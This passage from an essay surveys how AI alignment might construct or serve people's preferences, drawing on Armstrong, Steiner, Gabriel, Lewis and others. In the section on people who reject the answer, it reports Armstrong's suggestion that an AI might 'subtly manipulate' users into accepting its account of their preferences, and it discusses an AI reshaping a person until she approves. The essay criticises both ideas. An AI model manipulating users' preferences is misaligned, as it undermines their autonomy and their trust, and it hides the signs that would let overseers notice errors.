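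Armstrong relies mainly on the person's own preferences to prevent disasters. If her combined views on pain and autonomy favoured killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone should outweigh them. He would also have the designers check the finished function against a few criteria of their own, since some fears are hard to express as comparisons in a mental model. Their judgement could override the person's, which Armstrong thinks may be unavoidable because most people have never thought about how to combine preferences.

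### Why a utility function, and why construct it

Armstrong acknowledges that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He still wants to turn them into one because he thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of goal when an agent modifies itself, and easier to carry over to new situations. If people's preferences will settle into some fixed form anyway, he would rather start from an adequate one than let them drift.

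*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges this goal, arguing that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. A woman deciding whether to move abroad for work or stay near her ailing father may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. The agenda would assign her a rate, perhaps based only on the answer she happened to give when asked.

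Armstrong says that the machine constructs the utility function rather than discovering one that already existed. He thinks it would be dangerous to design a machine on the assumption that it could find a single correct function, because none of the moral theories that say there is one provides an effective way to find it. He aims for an adequate result and expects many different ways of calculating the function to be good enough.

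### When the person rejects the answer

A preference that refers to itself can break the procedure. For example, "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself a simple meta-preference, so applying it reduces its own weight. In 2018 Armstrong handled values that refer to one another by applying them in every possible order and averaging the results. In the 2019 agenda, each meta-preference can instead refer only to preferences below it, and self-referential preferences remain an open problem.

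The everyday version is a person who rejects whatever preferences the machine attributes to her. Armstrong's 2018 post covers this under the heading "You're not the boss of me!". He suggests that if she would object equally to any answer, the machine may as well ignore the objection, and if she would object more to some answers than others, it can take that into account. In the agenda, he suggests involving her in building the function so that she is more willing to accept it. He adds that if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it.

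Asked why the AI might manipulate people into accepting its account of their true preferences, Armstrong said that people's preferences are inconsistent and that they would probably reject any such account. A commenter suggested letting people change their minds instead, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. Someone who rejects the account because it is wrong may also sound just like someone who rejects it because a machine produced it. Manipulating both into accepting it would remove one of the few signs that the calculation had failed. It would also conflict with the rest of the agenda, which tries hard to prevent the AI from influencing the preferences it is learning.

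Even when the procedure works as intended, it may produce a morally ugly utility function. The agenda removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes, or makes them conditional on the facts, but it does not remove cruel ones. Armstrong accepts that a bigot's utility function will be bigoted. Meta-preferences would help if the bigot were ashamed of his prejudice, but would give it more weight if he were proud of it. Armstrong has suggested removing people's desires to harm others before combining different people's utility functions, but he left that step outside the agenda.

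### Objections from Dai and Steiner

Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to handle the step that extends preferences to new situations. Wei Dai, who has written about the difficulty of getting AI to do philosophy, questioned this. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences but does not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Dai thought the machine would first have to learn how people work out what they mean by such ideas, that is, how they do philosophy. Armstrong conceded that machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all", but he thought the difficulty lay in the earlier step of working out what a person's concepts refer to.

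Dai also objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. The scheme uses a person's meta-preferences to settle her final values, so bad ones could become permanent before anyone had worked out how to correct them. Dai would worry less if the subject were a philosopher such as William MacAskill. Armstrong replied that in bad cases he would give the ordinary preferences more weight than the meta-preferences. That seems sensible for someone whose harsh ideology is at odds with his kindness to the people around him. But someone has to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and if the designer decides, the person's own view of her desires no longer settles the matter.

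Charlie Steiner argued that there are no "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against, because people are physical systems and preferences appear only in a model of them. On this view, once the designers have chosen a model and a learning procedure, there is nothing further to get right. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. This is awkward if two versions of the procedure give different answers about the smoker, because no further fact about her can show which is correct. The choice has to rest on something else, such as which version she would prefer.

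In a longer reply, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner compared the plan to early work on image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand until large models with far more computing power did better. He suspected that the agenda had too many hand-designed parts. He was especially wary of asking people how to combine their preferences, because their answers would often be "disastrous if implemented". If the smoker declares after a bad night that her cravings should count for nothing, for example, the machine has to decide whether she has stated a principle or is just fed up.

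### Later work

Armstrong gave the agenda at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of containing some ideas very useful to other methods. Rebecca Gorman and Armstrong (2022) returned to its starting point, arguing that revealed preferences are an insufficient guide to what people actually prefer, partly because irrelevant changes in how options are presented can alter people's choices.

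By then Armstrong was also working on concept extrapolation, the problem of extending an AI's concepts and goals sensibly to situations unlike those it learned them in. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he explains that an AI becomes more capable partly by improving its model of the world. If its goals keep the definitions they had under the old model, the results could be terrible, so the goals need to change along with the model. The sorting robot had already faced a small version of this problem when purple cubes started to arrive. It could ignore them, treat them as partly red, or put them in a bin of their own, and its existing preferences did not determine which. Concept extrapolation addresses the part of the agenda that Dai had criticized, but it does not settle how much a smoker's wish to stop should count against her craving.

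Steiner took up that question more directly in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts that began in 2021. He points out that two observers can agree on all the data about a reluctant addict, yet one can describe him as wanting heroin and the other as not wanting it. The series takes its name from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. The usual worry is that an AI will pursue an imperfect measure of a person's true values. Steiner drops the idea of true values and compares different interpretations of the person with one another. He argues that making the world extremely good according to one interpretation often makes it bad according to others. An AI that interpreted the addict as wanting heroin and supplied as much as possible would do very well by that interpretation and terribly by the other.

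Steiner concludes that an AI should model people in the way they want it to model them. *Goodhart: Endgame* counts modelling people in ways that conflict with their meta-preferences as a kind of bad behaviour in its own right. The AI would therefore treat the reluctant addict's craving as an affliction if that is how he wants the AI to see it. But the AI has to learn how he wants to be modelled from the addict himself, using some model of him that it already has. Steiner recognises this circularity and thinks it acceptable. The AI still needs a first model, which its designers have to choose before the addict has had any say.

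## What people would want if they were informed and rational

Designers could base their first model of the addict on what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, calls these wants informed preferences in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) and considers them as one of six possible goals for an AI system. Four of the others are a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those her behaviour suggests) and interests. The last is values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society.

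### What information repairs

Gabriel thinks it is hard to infer preferences from behaviour, but his main objections to relying on them would apply even if a machine could infer them perfectly. People want things that harm them, because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, care too little about the future or mean to hurt themselves. They also want to control other people's private lives, and some want to see others suffer. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. Someone who has mostly known hardship may ask for very little, and a system that took her requests at face value would be acting on preferences shaped by deprivation.

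Informed preferences are those a person would have if she were informed and instrumentally rational, that is, good at choosing means to her ends. They correct many mistakes. A man who drinks from a well without knowing it is contaminated has an informed preference for other water. Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so designers have to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they do observe. Observation alone cannot justify the choice of filter.

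Information does not make people kind or prudent either. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and instrumental rationality are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others. For example, a man who wants to ruin his neighbour would use the information to do it more efficiently. Information may also only partly undo the effects of hardship on what people want. Gabriel describes people who mistakenly believe they are entitled to nothing better, and someone could correct that belief. But if hardship has also changed a woman's tastes, she may know all her options and still want little.

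Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that reason also applies to ends, so devoting one's life to counting blades of grass would be irrational. Gabriel considers this view too contested to rely on, since even philosophers who accept it disagree about which ends are rational.

### From interests to fair principles

Gabriel next considers interests, such as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. People disagree less about these, and an AI that served these interests would not assist in self-harm. However, it might press a contented smoker to quit as firmly as a reluctant one.

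Gabriel's own reason for going further is that interests conflict. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and punishing an innocent scapegoat may be in a society's, but neither is right. An AI also needs some way to decide whose interests count, including those of animals and future people. He concludes that it should follow moral principles, and that these should be chosen fairly because even if someone found the true moral theory, others could reasonably disagree, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. He suggests three ways to find fair principles: looking for existing agreement, perhaps on human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society; and voting and public debate. People should also still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice.

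Gabriel does not mention Frankfurt or second-order desires. He uses "reflective endorsement" to mean people's endorsement of shared principles, whereas Frankfurt was concerned with a person's attitude to her own desires.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a later report that he led, adds that suitable principles may vary with local customs and the task. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling criticise two common goals, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both goals give too little guidance when an AI deals with several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify how AI systems operate. Gabriel's approach suits disputes between people better than the smoker's dispute with herself.

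### Informed desires and endorsed desires

A smoker may know every risk and still want to smoke, while wishing she did not want to. More facts will not change her desire to smoke, and a system that serves informed preferences has no clear reason to withhold the cigarettes. The system can also consider her wish not to want to smoke, since that preference is informed too, but the designer still has to decide how much each should count.

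People can also endorse a desire that rests on a mistake. Suppose a student believes she is a "visual learner" and wants every lesson in diagrams. She is pleased to have this preference because she thinks it shows self-knowledge. There is little evidence that people learn better when teaching matches such a style, so a rule that gave endorsed desires extra weight would increase the influence of her mistake. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report from their earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences.

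Higher-order desires can also rest on mistakes. A man may try to rid himself of his attraction to men because someone taught him that it is an illness. A system that took this meta-preference at face value would help him suppress a desire that he might accept if he were better informed. Armstrong's agenda partly avoids the problem by removing preferences that depend on factual errors, which is a step towards informed preferences.

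### Lewis and the ideal adviser

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis argues that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is an addict who desires a drug-induced daze but wants to be rid of that desire, and so does not value the daze. Lewis then defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, by which he means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

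The smoker would have to imagine life with and without cigarettes vividly and accurately, and then see which life she wanted to want. Reading the statistics on lung cancer would not be enough. The man who thinks his attraction is an illness might stop wishing it away once he could picture a life in which he acted on it. The account is still open to Watson's objection, however vividly people imagine their alternatives. An AI would also find it difficult to predict what people would want to want under these conditions, since most have never imagined their alternatives so fully.

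Peter Railton proposed a related test in the 1980s. He imagined a version of a person with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and identified the person's good with what this adviser would want her actual self to want. The adviser chooses for her actual self rather than for herself because the two can need different things. If the actual person is lost, for example, she needs a map that the adviser would have no use for.

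David Sobel objected in 1994 that such an adviser may be impossible. To compare lives properly, she would need to know what each is like to live, but the experience of some lives depends on not knowing the others. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers many other ways of living cannot experience an Amish life the way a person who has known nothing else does. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but she would eventually have to remember them all and compare them from a single point of view. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people's characters affect how they take in information, so an adviser who could appreciate every life might be very unlike the person she advises. The smoker could then reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should determine what is good for her.

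These objections are strongest against requiring full information. The smoker may need to know only a few things about nicotine and withdrawal, and a former smoker could tell her most of them. A system that made only modest corrections like these would not need a perfect adviser, but its designers would have to decide which corrections were enough.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed aligning AI with people's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Gabriel describes as a single combined version of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and "were more the people we wished we were". This last condition makes meta-preferences part of the idealisation, since it would remove the craving of a smoker who wishes she had none before working out what she wants. Yudkowsky also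 wanted the extrapolation itself to proceed as people would wish. Both conditions give higher-order desires a great deal of authority. If the man who is ashamed of his attraction lost it before he learned that it is not an illness, he might never discover his mistake.

### Who chooses the ideal conditions

Philosophers and economists usually define idealised preferences as those a person would have after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin, Armstrong and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Trusting calm judgement over passionate judgement requires a view about which preferences should count, and not everyone shares that view. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in their more emotional moments. A woman who decides in a rush of feeling to have a child may think that a month of careful deliberation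 would have led her to the wrong decision.

This objection is stronger against calm and lengthy reflection than against factual correction. If someone asks for the train to Leeds because she thinks her sister lives there, telling her that her sister has moved to York serves a purpose she already has. Franklin and colleagues also cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones, but consistency is a poor sign of a true preference, since an addict's desires are also highly consistent.

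Letting each person choose her own conditions is also circular. The woman may trust her feelings when she is excited and her lists when she is calm, so the answer depends on when someone asks. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) respond to the same difficulty differently, arguing in *Full-Stack Alignment* that neither corrected preferences nor meta-preferences can supply the standards they depend on. Someone has to decide what counts as "full information", or which conditions make a choice unreliable, and these decisions depend on judgements about human flourishing and authenticity that come from outside the preferences. Gabriel and Franklin are among the paper's authors.

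### Preferences about how preferences change

Suppose a video platform reduced the smoker's craving by showing her images too briefly for her to notice. She would have the desires she wanted, but she might still object to the method. Her objection would reflect what Franklin and colleagues call a preference-change preference, a preference about how one's preferences form. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because it prevents people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. This view rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

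The draft of the European Union's AI Act, which they also cite, was narrower. It banned subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm by distorting behaviour, so it might have allowed the platform's helpful images, which Colburn's argument would rule out. That argument also counts against Armstrong's own earlier suggestion that an AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting its account of their preferences. Colburn's argument is harder to apply when someone chooses an obscure method for herself. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to help her quit knows the purpose of the treatment, even if she never understands how it works.

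Kanwal and Tran try to express limits on preference change mathematically. In their model, a person's preferences are a state, θ, that changes over time and that the AI's actions can alter. The AI tries to improve her well-being within certain constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her final preferences, stay below a set limit. If this were the only constraint, an AI could satisfy it by changing her until she approved of whatever it had done.

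A separate constraint limits the AI's influence. At each step, the designer measures the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. This distance must stay below one limit at every step, and the total over all steps must stay below another. The constraint narrows the loophole, but it measures only how far her preferences move, not in which direction. Suppose the smoker's craving would have a strength of 0.6 without help and 0.2 with it. The distance is 0.4, or 4.8 in total if it lasts for twelve monthly steps. An advertiser's AI that raised someone else's craving from 0.2 to 0.6 for a year would produce the same distance and the same total.

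Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already addicted, and that someone must judge which changes are improvements. They call their constraints meta-preferences, but in their model, designers impose the constraints whether or not the person has any such preference about her own desires.

Requiring every possible version of the person to approve would not remove the need for judgement. Kanwal and Tran discuss a test from Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI's plan must be at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might hold. Inaction always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that an AI following the test would often do nothing. If one of the smoker's possible standards favoured her craving, that standard could prevent the AI from even offering her nicotine patches.

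### Preferences as evidence of values

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment. In their model, people construct preferences from their values and reasons in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where she can, and then decides. The smoker might judge tonight's cigarette by its pleasure, its effect on her health and the dependence it feeds. An AI that records only her decision learns little about these standards. The paper treats preferences as evidence from which an AI can learn what a person values.

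They regard informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people change their minds because they have learned something or thought harder. But someone may practise an art form to appreciate it, and come to love it. Her new preferences need not be any better informed than her old ones, so information cannot settle which set an AI should serve. The same is true when preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, though most people would say that something had gone wrong in that case.

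Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want a general-purpose AI to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant is uncertain about what people want and leaves hard choices to them. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. If the smoker asked at midnight where to buy cigarettes, the assistant might mention her plan to quit and then answer. It is less clear whether it should answer on the tenth night in a row. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. Much like Gabriel, they want the people affected to negotiate the standards.

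Their approach also requires deciding which evidence to trust. They favour giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, although two of them, Franklin and Hal Ashton, had co-written the 2022 warning that some people find their true preferences in emotion.

Much alignment research still uses preferences in place of values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They began with papers that cite four influential works, mostly about training AI on human feedback, so their sample probably leans towards preference-based methods.

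### Developers' written rules

AI companies now include related ideas in the documents that guide their models. OpenAI's current Model Spec asks models to serve what people value, within limits that the company sets, and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance on the chatbot that users would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping the person find other sources.

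Edelman and colleagues call the general approach "values-as-text" and cite an earlier version of the Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI method as examples. They object that it relies on a language model to interpret the text without a settled account of what values are. To apply Anthropic's test, Claude has to estimate what a user would endorse, often from little more than the conversation. The user with a report due who asked a chatbot to "just decide for me" might be happy to have had a direct answer, but someone who had been handing over her decisions for months and wished she could stop might type the same words.
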